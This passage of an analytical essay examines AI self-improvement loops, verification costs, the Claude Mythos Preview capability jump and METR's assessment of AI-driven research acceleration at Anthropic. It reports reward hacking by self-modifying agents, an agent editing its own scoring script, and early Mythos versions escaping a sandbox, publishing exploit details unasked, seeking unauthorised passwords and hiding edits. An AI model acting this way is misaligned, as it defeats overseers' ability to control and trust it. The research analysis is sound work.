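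Model size made a large difference. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion versions broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights. The 9-billion version submitted its edit anyway, and its score fell from 47.5% to zero. The evidence comes from one model family with very few sessions per size, but it suggests that scaling can enable a kind of self-improvement that smaller models can't manage.

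### The cost of checking

Testing a modified agent usually costs far more than writing the modification. In the DGM, running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code and went through that test, so it accounted for roughly $14,000 of the $22,000 total, not counting the longer tests for the strongest agents.

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures this overhead in tokens for several methods that improve an agent as it works through a series of programming tasks. In three of them, checking took 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of the tokens used for self-improvement. With each of these methods, self-improvement used more tokens than the tasks did. One method used 497 million tokens to retest its old versions during a series of 89 tasks, and 182 million to attempt the tasks.

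In a much simpler method, the agent revised a single short note about its recent failures after every four tasks, without testing the note. This method matched or beat the accuracy of the three more complex methods in every comparison and used about two thirds fewer tokens. The differences in accuracy were often only a few tasks, so the safe conclusion is that the extra checking did not improve accuracy in these experiments.

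Self-improvement that uses many tokens at first might still save tokens over a longer period. In one comparison, such a method used 578 million tokens on improvement, then 30 million fewer than the note method on the 89 tasks themselves. If that saving continued, it would offset the tokens used on improvement after about 1,700 tasks, which is a lot for one user but very little for a company whose agents handle millions.

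Testing time also limits how fast the loop can run. If tests take 80% of each round, an agent that writes its changes instantly makes the loop only 1.25 times as fast. The DGM produced a new agent about every four hours and AIDE² about every two. ELITE skipped the task tests and finished its ten rounds in 4.9 hours, while a rerun of the DGM took 43. ELITE still needed basic checks that each new agent ran properly. Without them, its SWE-bench Pro score ended at 59.4%, no higher than at the start.

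Smaller gains take larger tests to detect. If two agents each solve about half of 200 tasks, chance typically moves the difference between their scores by 5 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes 25 times as many tasks, or 5,000 for each agent. At the DGM's prices, that would cost about $29,000 per agent. A loop that relies on smaller tests will sometimes accept a change that has no effect or does harm, and every later version inherits it.

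A company with enough computers can run many tests at once, so this is partly a limit on money and compute. The limit still gives people some protection against a sudden gain, because a loop that has to test its changes can't move faster than its slowest necessary test. That protection weakens as tests take less time or compute. Testing is a bigger obstacle for the research loops at large AI companies, where testing an idea can require training a model.

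### Are readable agents safer than larger models?

In 2023 Christiano argued that building better agents is a safer way to reach a given level of ability than building larger models. The agents he had in mind break a task into steps that people can understand and pass readable text from one step to the next, so people can inspect each step and intervene. They can also reach the same overall ability with a less capable model, and Christiano thought that a smaller, simpler model was less likely to conceal aims of its own.

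Christiano also argued that improving agents early would make a sudden jump in capabilities less likely, because it would use up the easy gains. Companies were spending billions on larger models and very little on agents, so a small investment in agents later could have produced a large jump. Christiano guessed that each day of faster progress from better agents would be followed by about half a day of slower progress later, when time would be more valuable for safety work.

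In ELITE, runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $8 each and raised the SWE-bench Pro score by 25.6 points on average. The gain was large because the starting scaffold was poor. A company that tests a new model only in a basic scaffold could therefore seriously underestimate what users will get it to do a few hours later.

Critics replied that developers would train models on whole tasks, which would move the planning out of the readable steps and into the model. Christiano also expected developers to train the results of good agents back into their models, but hoped they would reward each step based on an overseer's judgment, not the final outcome. He guessed that training on outcomes would make only a marginal difference to performance.

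That guess was wrong, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved greatly when trained with rewards for final answers. The critics were largely right that the ability would move into the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that better models have taken over some of the scaffold's work, and Zhu and colleagues present Recursa's written knowledge as future training data for the model.

Scaffolds still matter, though. Tools and external memory are outside the model by definition, and even with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, ELITE raised an established agent's SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3%. But these gains come on top of larger models. Christiano compared two ways of reaching the same ability, whereas companies have pursued both at once.

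The evidence on readability is mixed. Readability clearly helped with agent 114, because the deleted labels showed up as a few lines in a record of code changes. A similar trick inside a model's weights would have been much harder to find. But Christiano was relying on interfaces that people design, and the DGM and AIDE² produce them by search. Srikanth and colleagues admit that their final agents are complex and that they don't know which parts matter. One rule in the best agent, meant to guard against lucky scores, changed no decisions in the tests they replayed.

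That agent also patched a scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed. The repair was sensible, but it shows that the agent could change how its own work was scored. Christiano had thought agents might become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. Agent 114 and the 55% rate in AIDE²'s first agent are evidence against that.

Christiano still seems right that a scaffold edit, unlike a training run, leaves a record that people can read and undo. This advantage shrinks as edits accumulate faster than people read them.

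### Clune's case for building these systems

Jeff Clune, a senior author on the DGM work, has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. He takes the dangers seriously, but argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that superintelligent AI could cure diseases and relieve poverty, and that these benefits probably outweigh the risks. He also argues that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be among those who do.

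The second reason is weaker than it sounds. Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, another capable company may make it arrive sooner, which matters if safety researchers need the time. Clune also has a financial interest in the answer, which the essay discloses.

Clune's third reason is that the same methods can find failures in AI systems. Rainbow Teaming builds an archive of varied prompts that make a model misbehave, much as the DGM builds an archive of agents. Automated Capability Discovery has one model explore what another can do, including things its developers did not expect. Clune also cites Foundation Model Self-Play, which searches for new strategies through competition. Developers can then use these findings to correct the model.

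This is the strongest part of the case, because a failure is often easy to confirm once a search has found it. For example, developers can run a prompt and see whether it produces the harmful answer. A similar search found the adversary that beat KataGo, but KataGo's developers couldn't fully repair the weakness it exposed. An attacker can also use the same search to find failures first. Developers can run these searches on existing models without building agents that rewrite themselves, so the third reason supports the search methods more than it supports the company.

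## Claude Mythos Preview: how far scaling explains a sudden gain

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it had decided not to sell to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write programs that exploited them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work.

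Most of the self-improvement loops described so far levelled off within a few rounds. Mythos Preview showed a sudden gain in capability, which Anthropic credits to human researchers, not to earlier Claude models. If that is right, a company can produce a capability jump with little help from a self-improvement loop.

### How large the jump was

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview plots Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161.

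Until then the scores had risen by 15.7 points a year. At that rate, 8 points would take

8 / 15.7 × 12 ≈ 6.1 months

They took two months, so Anthropic made about three months of earlier progress per month.

Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it, then divided the second slope by the first. Its own estimates of this ratio range from 1.86 to 4.3. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the second slope is 67.4 points a year. Over two months that comes to about 11 points, or 8.6 months of earlier progress, although the graph seems to show a rise of only 8. The difference may arise because a fitted line need not pass through Opus 4.6's actual score. If the second line starts about three points below that score, it has to rise 11 points to reach Mythos Preview. The 8-point rise was also read from the graph by eye and could easily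 be off by a point or two.

Moving the breakpoint back to the previous model, Opus 4.5, cuts the second slope to 28.8 points a year because the fit spreads the same jump over a longer period. Opus 4.5 came out about two and a half months before Opus 4.6. At the old pace, that period would add about 3 points, so the total is 11 points in four and a half months, or roughly 30 a year. The lower ratio describes the average pace since Opus 4.5, while the higher one depends almost entirely on a single new model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* handles this choice better, by using a statistical criterion to determine whether the data justify a breakpoint at all.

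Mythos Preview's score is also unusually uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it well. When Anthropic recalculated the index later in April, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend. The trend rises 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it.

Mythos Preview's jump looks smaller against the industry's trend than against Anthropic's own. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale, which includes models from OpenAI and Google, and found Mythos Preview roughly on trend. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so part of its sudden gain may have been catching up.

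Other tests of the same two models give very different impressions:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | about 153 | about 161 |
| Length of task completed half the time | about 12 hours | at least 16 hours (early version) |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
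| Complete takeovers among about 7,000 software targets | 0 | 10 |

METR measured the task lengths. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the early version. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tests are unreliable above 16 hours, so the figure mostly shows that METR had run out of hard tasks. At 80% reliability, where the tests still work, the early version managed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, compared with about an hour for Opus 4.6.

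Anthropic kept training the model after METR's test. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* used the capability index to estimate that the April version would complete 33.8-hour tasks at 50% reliability and 4.6-hour tasks at 80%. On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026) had used a similar method in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* and estimated 16 hours at 50%. The two 50% estimates differ by about a factor of two, partly because task length grows exponentially with the index, so a small difference in the score produces a large difference in hours.

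The hacking results are the most dramatic, and a computer can check them exactly. In the Firefox test, the model had to turn a known crash into a program that read a secret file and copied it elsewhere. But the test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, and almost every success used the same two flaws. A model that could recognise and exploit those two could pass most of the attempts, so the 181 successes were not all separate discoveries. Mythos Preview could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

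Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and put the April version about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and the evidence that it was much better at finding them is weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose sharply in April and May, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real.

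### More compute, better methods or help from AI

The simplest explanation for the sudden gain is a larger training run. Anthropic has not published the model's size or training compute, but Todd notes that it costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times larger. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that its training took about 10^27 operations. That would be close to the industry's long-term trend, though possibly a big step for Anthropic. It would also fit the finding that Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's trend but not the industry's.

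Results from the next models also suggest that size explains the gain. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was only one point above Anthropic's old trend. If Anthropic had found new methods that worked equally well at any size, Opus 4.7 should have gained from them too, unless they came too late for its training. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in code-breaking. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 broke 30, 34 and 36 of 49 encryption schemes, while Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, broke 42, including four that no other Claude model in the comparison broke.

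Anthropic instead says it traced the gains to specific research advances that people made without significant help from AI. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to publish, because competitors could use the details. The two explanations are compatible if the research made a larger model worth training, but outsiders can't check.

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that the model was not a break in the trend once one allows for its size and the time that had passed. The same post treats the renewed ability to increase size as a break in its own right. That is a sensible way to separate the two questions. Capability may have followed from scale in the usual way, while the scale itself rose in a step.

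Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but it could not have sped up most of its own development, so the relevant speedup is the one from earlier models. In a February survey, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 doubled productivity. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which predates the Mythos announcement, put the real speedup of research engineering at about 1.6-fold. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup raises the overall rate of progress only about 1.2-fold, since research also needs compute for experiments.

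At 1.2 times the old pace, two months of work yield 2.4 months of progress, far short of six. Even a full year at that pace would put a company only 2.4 months ahead, and part of that lead would already have appeared in Opus 4.6. AI help is therefore a poor explanation for most of the April jump. Anthropic also followed up on several early reports that Mythos Preview itself had made a major research contribution, and found that each contribution was smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind.

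Anthropic's reasoning about the future is less convincing. It estimated that staff would need to be roughly 40 times as productive before progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that a public model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times, and asks Anthropic to publish its own model or let outsiders review it. The difference matters because staff who are already four times as productive are halfway to eight but only a tenth of the way to 40.

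The jump could also be partly a fluke. One model with wide error bars can't establish a new trend, and Anthropic acknowledges that choosing other reasonable benchmarks would have changed the score.

A few experiments could separate these explanations. Anthropic could compare a model of the new size trained with the old methods to one of the old size trained with the new methods. It could also give AI tools to some research teams and not others, which would measure the speedup better than asking people to guess. Outsiders mostly have to wait for later models. If the gain came from a one-off increase in compute, later scores should rise at the old pace from a higher level. If the original score was a fluke, they should fall back towards the old trend. If AI is contributing more and more to AI research, they should keep rising at the steeper pace.

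Later evidence suggests a sudden gain followed by faster progress. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June and found its advance consistent with roughly the existing trend. By November, however, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted new METR data as showing that Anthropic's progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted those data and found that they do not fit a jump at Mythos Preview alone, but fit quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. Scale probably explains most of the jump, but the steeper slope must have another cause.

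### Why a smooth loss can hide an abrupt ability

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They say the skill "emerged" from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work unaided.

Scaling laws are little help in predicting a sudden gain like this one. Under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, five times the compute lowers a model's loss by about 8%, but that drop is almost no guide to whether the model can break into a browser.

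Part of the reason is that, as in the earlier ten-step example, small gains in accuracy multiply over a long task. A model that gets each of n steps right with probability p completes the task with probability p^n, so the same improvement in p looks more abrupt as n grows:

| Accuracy per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
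| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A tester who uses only the 20-step task would see almost no change as the success rate per step rises from 70% to 80%. Between 80% and 95%, success on the whole task rises from 1% to 36%.

Hacking has this structure, because a complete attack combines several parts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack. Outside testing by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed the same difference. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on separate hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

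But multiplying the success rates of individual steps can't explain the whole Firefox result. If p is the success rate per step and L = −log p is the average loss per step, the success rate over n steps is e^(−nL). Going from about 2 successes in 300 attempts to 181 in 250 therefore requires L to fall about fifteenfold, whatever n is. No plausible increase in compute lowers a model's general loss by that much. Either the model improved far more at these steps than at predicting text in general, or the test exaggerated the change. Both are likely, since a model that learned to exploit one of the two easiest flaws would suddenly pass most attempts.

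Researchers argued about sudden gains like this years before Mythos Preview. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored near zero on three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply.

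Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness of the gains often came from how the tests were scored. A test that requires every digit of a sum to be right gives no credit for getting most of them right. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong symbols, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that small models scored slightly above zero, where earlier tests had measured zero.

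That reply settled less than its title suggests. It showed that many sudden gains had gradual causes, and that a developer who measures partial progress can sometimes predict them. OpenAI had already predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a coding test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But an attacker gets nothing from an exploit that almost works, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for safety. Later work also found abilities that appear only once a model's loss falls below some level, even on smoother measures. The practical disagreement is now mostly about which abilities developers can usefully forecast, and how far ahead.

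The choice of test can account for some of Mythos Preview's sudden gain, but not all of it. Carlini and colleagues ran models on about 7,000 software targets and graded the crashes by severity. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the number of mild crashes roughly doubled, while the number of complete takeovers went from none to ten. This finer grading makes the gain look less like an entirely new ability. Yet Epoch AI's index, which averages over many tests, still put the model seven months ahead of trend.

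### Danger without self-improvement

Yudkowsky did much to popularise the idea of recursive self-improvement, but he no longer bases his case that AI is dangerous on it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that companies grow AI models through training instead of designing them, so nobody can specify or reliably read the aims that result. Training on increasingly hard tasks rewards planning and persistence, which are useful for almost any aim, including ones the developers never wanted. If companies keep making models more capable, a model will eventually be able to pursue such aims despite human resistance. This argument applies whether the capability came from a bigger data centre or from the model's own research.

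They also doubt that people will know in advance when AI is about to reach the dangerous level. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains and are only about three times as large, but humans can do vastly more. Scaling alone might take AI past a similar threshold. Developers would then have to rely on safety methods that they had tested only on weaker models, with no second chance if the methods failed.

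Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this last step still needs a sudden leap. If capabilities grow gradually, people can study models that are dangerous but not yet overwhelming, and correct their methods as they go. The philosopher Will MacAskill similarly complained that the book assumes a huge gap between harmless and unstoppable systems without giving enough reason to expect one. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that even a gradual series contains a first model capable of taking over, and that lessons from its predecessors may not carry over to it. That is true, but the number and usefulness of those lessons depend on how different the predecessors are, and therefore on the size of the steps.

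Mythos Preview is good evidence for the first half of their case. A dangerous ability arrived quickly, apparently as a side effect of general improvement, and most of the gain did not come from a self-improvement loop. Mythos Preview is much weaker evidence for a leap beyond human control. It was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to the early version in hacking ability. Christiano estimates that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of its field. The smaller lead of Mythos Preview fits his expectation that big jumps are rare where many companies already spend heavily. But a lead of a few months can still cause serious harm if defenders need longer than that to repair their software.

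### How much warning there was

Before Mythos Preview was trained, it was clear that models were getting better at hacking. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models already had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable improvement. Opus 4.6's two successful Firefox exploits in 300 attempts were a more specific hint, because further training can make a rare ability reliable, as it did for the self-trained models. But nobody could have predicted from that success rate that the next model would succeed in most attempts.

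Anthropic's first specific warning came during training, when early results suggested the model would be very capable in general. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a new model widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

The public had older information during those weeks. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was accurate, but Anthropic staff were already using an early version of that model's much more dangerous successor.

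A single day of review was also too short to reveal how the model could behave. In one later test, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a restricted computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for passwords they were not supposed to have, and one hid unauthorised edits from a project's change history. Attempts to conceal rule-breaking occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, and Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version.

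Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. Both judgements can be right. If a new model takes reckless actions half as often, but people trust it with ten times as much unsupervised work, they should expect five times as many incidents. Each incident can also do more damage if the model is skilled at hacking.

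Testing before release gave the clearest warning, but it had gaps. Some outside testers had only an early version, which failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems. According to Epoch AI, the version that Glasswing partners received completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability were also no longer informative, because Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the human thresholds on almost all of them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's experience to conclude that the model could not dramatically speed up AI research, and it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

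The warning was still enough for Anthropic to restrict the model before outsiders could misuse it widely. But neither Anthropic's safety policy nor any outside body required the restriction. Another company with the same test results could have released the model commercially.

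## Automated research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and outside evaluators attribute most of the current acceleration to AI. Google DeepMind reported that same month that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI also writes most of its production code.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each run a research loop that no single verifier fully covers. Tests can check the code and benchmarks can score a trained model, but people still have to judge which ideas deserve months of work.

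### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

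*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented". This included training metrics, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It worked from Anthropic's records and what the staff said about them.

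Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers go faster, which is plausible because a rival would gain a lot from knowing which methods worked. However, outsiders can see METR's conclusions but only the weaker part of the evidence for them.

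METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to soften its criticism.

### A year at nearly twice the old pace

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The results in Bot Mutiny's account depend a good deal on the analysis:

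| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |

METR's overall judgement is that the pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

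Including the recent unreleased models raises the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. It also makes it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the slope stayed the same, which Mowshowitz notes someone could argue from public models alone. According to Brinsa, METR dated the unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them.

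The lower figure for all developers is the main reason for caution. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so that part of the apparent acceleration is a correction, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including them makes the comparison less reliable. A third possibility is that Anthropic did speed up more than its competitors. Todd found that Anthropic had been behind the industry's trend before Mythos Preview, which suggests that at least some of the gain was catching up.

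Each month, Anthropic now makes as much progress as it used to make in 1.9 months. This acceleration is milder than the Mythos jump, when Anthropic made about three months of progress per month at the earlier pace, but it has lasted a year. Anthropic is therefore about 11 months ahead of its old trend, compared with about five months for Mythos Preview.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and stresses that this is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2.

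The 80% figure applies only to the current pace. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the figure doesn't mean that AI produced 80% of the whole year's extra progress. The public version also omits most of the reasoning behind the figure.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". By Clark's distinction, this AI-assisted research is prosaic recursive self-improvement, in which a company's productivity compounds, rather than the maximalist kind.

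The result was higher than many informed people expected, including METR's own team. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's finding is somewhat more credible because its team had expected little acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. It is harder to tell whether the loop could sustain itself with human labour and compute held fixed, which depends on how quickly research becomes more difficult.

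### From a doubled pace to researchers ten times as fast

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra means by this that each researcher does ten days of work in one day, including the thinking, reading and talking. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. Redwood Research calls the same idea "serial labor acceleration". The test is whether a company would swap all its AI tools for staff who worked that many times faster without them.

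Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each doubles every year, effective compute doubles twice a year. Twice that pace would be four doublings a year. Training compute would still provide only one, so algorithmic efficiency would have to provide the other three, improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms had provided two thirds of the original growth instead of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. This gives Cotra a range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

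The next step is from algorithms to people. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

This is a simple case of what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. With the same experiment compute, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

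Finally, ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of progress at the old rate raises the labour needed for the next by 50%, and that hiring increases the labour supply by 50% a year. If algorithms now improve three times as fast, six months uses up 18 months' worth of ideas. The labour needed rises 1.84-fold in that time, but hiring increases the supply only 1.22-fold, so AI has to make up the remaining factor of 1.5. Multiplying the range of 4 to 9 by 1.5 gives 6 to 13.5, and Cotra's "maybe" 10 is near the middle.

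### How well the tenfold figure holds up

The arithmetic is fine, but it magnifies any error in its starting point. If training compute and algorithms contributed equally to past growth, and AI makes the overall pace a times as fast, the necessary labour speed-up is (2a − 1)², before the adjustment for harder ideas:

| Overall acceleration credited to AI | Algorithmic progress must be | Researchers must be |
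|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternatives) | 1.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 (80% of the extra pace in the main estimate) | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 (all of the main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's alternatives) | 4.8 | 23 |

METR's range of uncertainty for the overall pace covers everything from a modest gain in office productivity to a complete transformation of research, even though the range looks manageable.

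The assumption that training compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues put growth in algorithmic efficiency at 2.5-fold a year. If training compute had been growing fourfold a year, doubling the overall pace of progress would require algorithms to improve 3.5 times as fast and researchers to work 12 times as fast.

The result depends even more on the equal weights for labour and experiment compute. To triple algorithmic progress, researchers need to be nine times as fast if labour has a weight of one half, about five times as fast if the weight is 0.7, and about 39 times as fast if it is 0.3. Cotra calls the function "very simple", and there is no strong evidence for choosing one half. The formula also assumes that extra labour always helps. If researchers mostly wait for chips, making them faster does very little,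 and some other cause would have to explain the doubled pace.

One such cause is better use of the chips. If AI helps researchers choose experiments that give twice as much information for the same compute, the requirement falls from ninefold to 4.5-fold. Faster growth in the supply of experiment compute would also lower it. METR's confident statement applies to training compute, not experiment compute.

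The calculation also treats index points as a measure of effective compute. If Anthropic has become better at training models for the kinds of tasks that appear in benchmarks, scores could rise twice as fast without effective compute growing twice as fast. This is probably the calculation's weakest assumption, and better economics can't fix it.

Code output provides a partial check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure and found with each that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumes that code is as good and as concise as before, and warns that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. If coding and all other work are weighted equally, an eightfold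 rise in code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. By the same formula, a tenfold rise in output through code alone would take a hundred times as much code. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires large gains in the rest of a researcher's work, such as planning and interpreting experiments, and there is much less evidence for those gains.

In April Anthropic estimated that its staff would have to be about 40 times as productive for progress to double. METR's finding makes that estimate look too cautious. If the pace has now doubled mainly because of AI, either staff are about 40 times as productive, which nobody claims, or doubling progress takes a smaller gain in productivity. The AI Futures Project's estimate of eight times fits much better. If METR is right about the pace, it seems likely that staff are several times as productive, but the evidence isn't precise enough to show whether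 the figure is four or ten.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Cotra is somewhat reassured by informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them work about 12 times as fast, but self-reported estimates like this have been unreliable in the past.

METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about the effect of AI tools. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the survey ran from February to April 2026 and covered 349 researchers, engineers and managers. Their median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. When asked the same question about different dates, they estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

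Speed increases more than value because people use a tool that makes work faster for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. An engineer who makes ten charts in the time that one used to take has worked ten times as fast, but nine of the charts may be worth very little. A company that adds up the speedups on individual tasks will overestimate how much more research it gets done.

The answers were fairly consistent, and METR removed only 3% of respondents for anomalies, but the estimates could still all be too high. METR's staff gave lower estimates than other respondents, possibly because studying the question makes people more sceptical or because they use the tools differently.

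People have badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed before. In METR's randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Newer tools have almost certainly changed the 19% figure, but they haven't made people better at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

In February, METR (2026) reported problems with its attempt to repeat the trial. Many developers would no longer take part because they would have had to do half of the tasks without AI. Those who rely on AI most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It concluded that AI probably sped developers up more than it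 had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

Cotra's formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate overall progress from researchers' speed. If researchers are twice as fast, in line with the survey's higher estimate, overall progress should be only about 1.2 times as fast. If they are 12 times as fast, it should be about 2.2 times as fast. METR's 1.9 is much closer to what the Anthropic staff report, but the survey covered a wider group of workers several months and several models earlier, so it doesn't refute the staff's reports.

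### Google DeepMind's different answer

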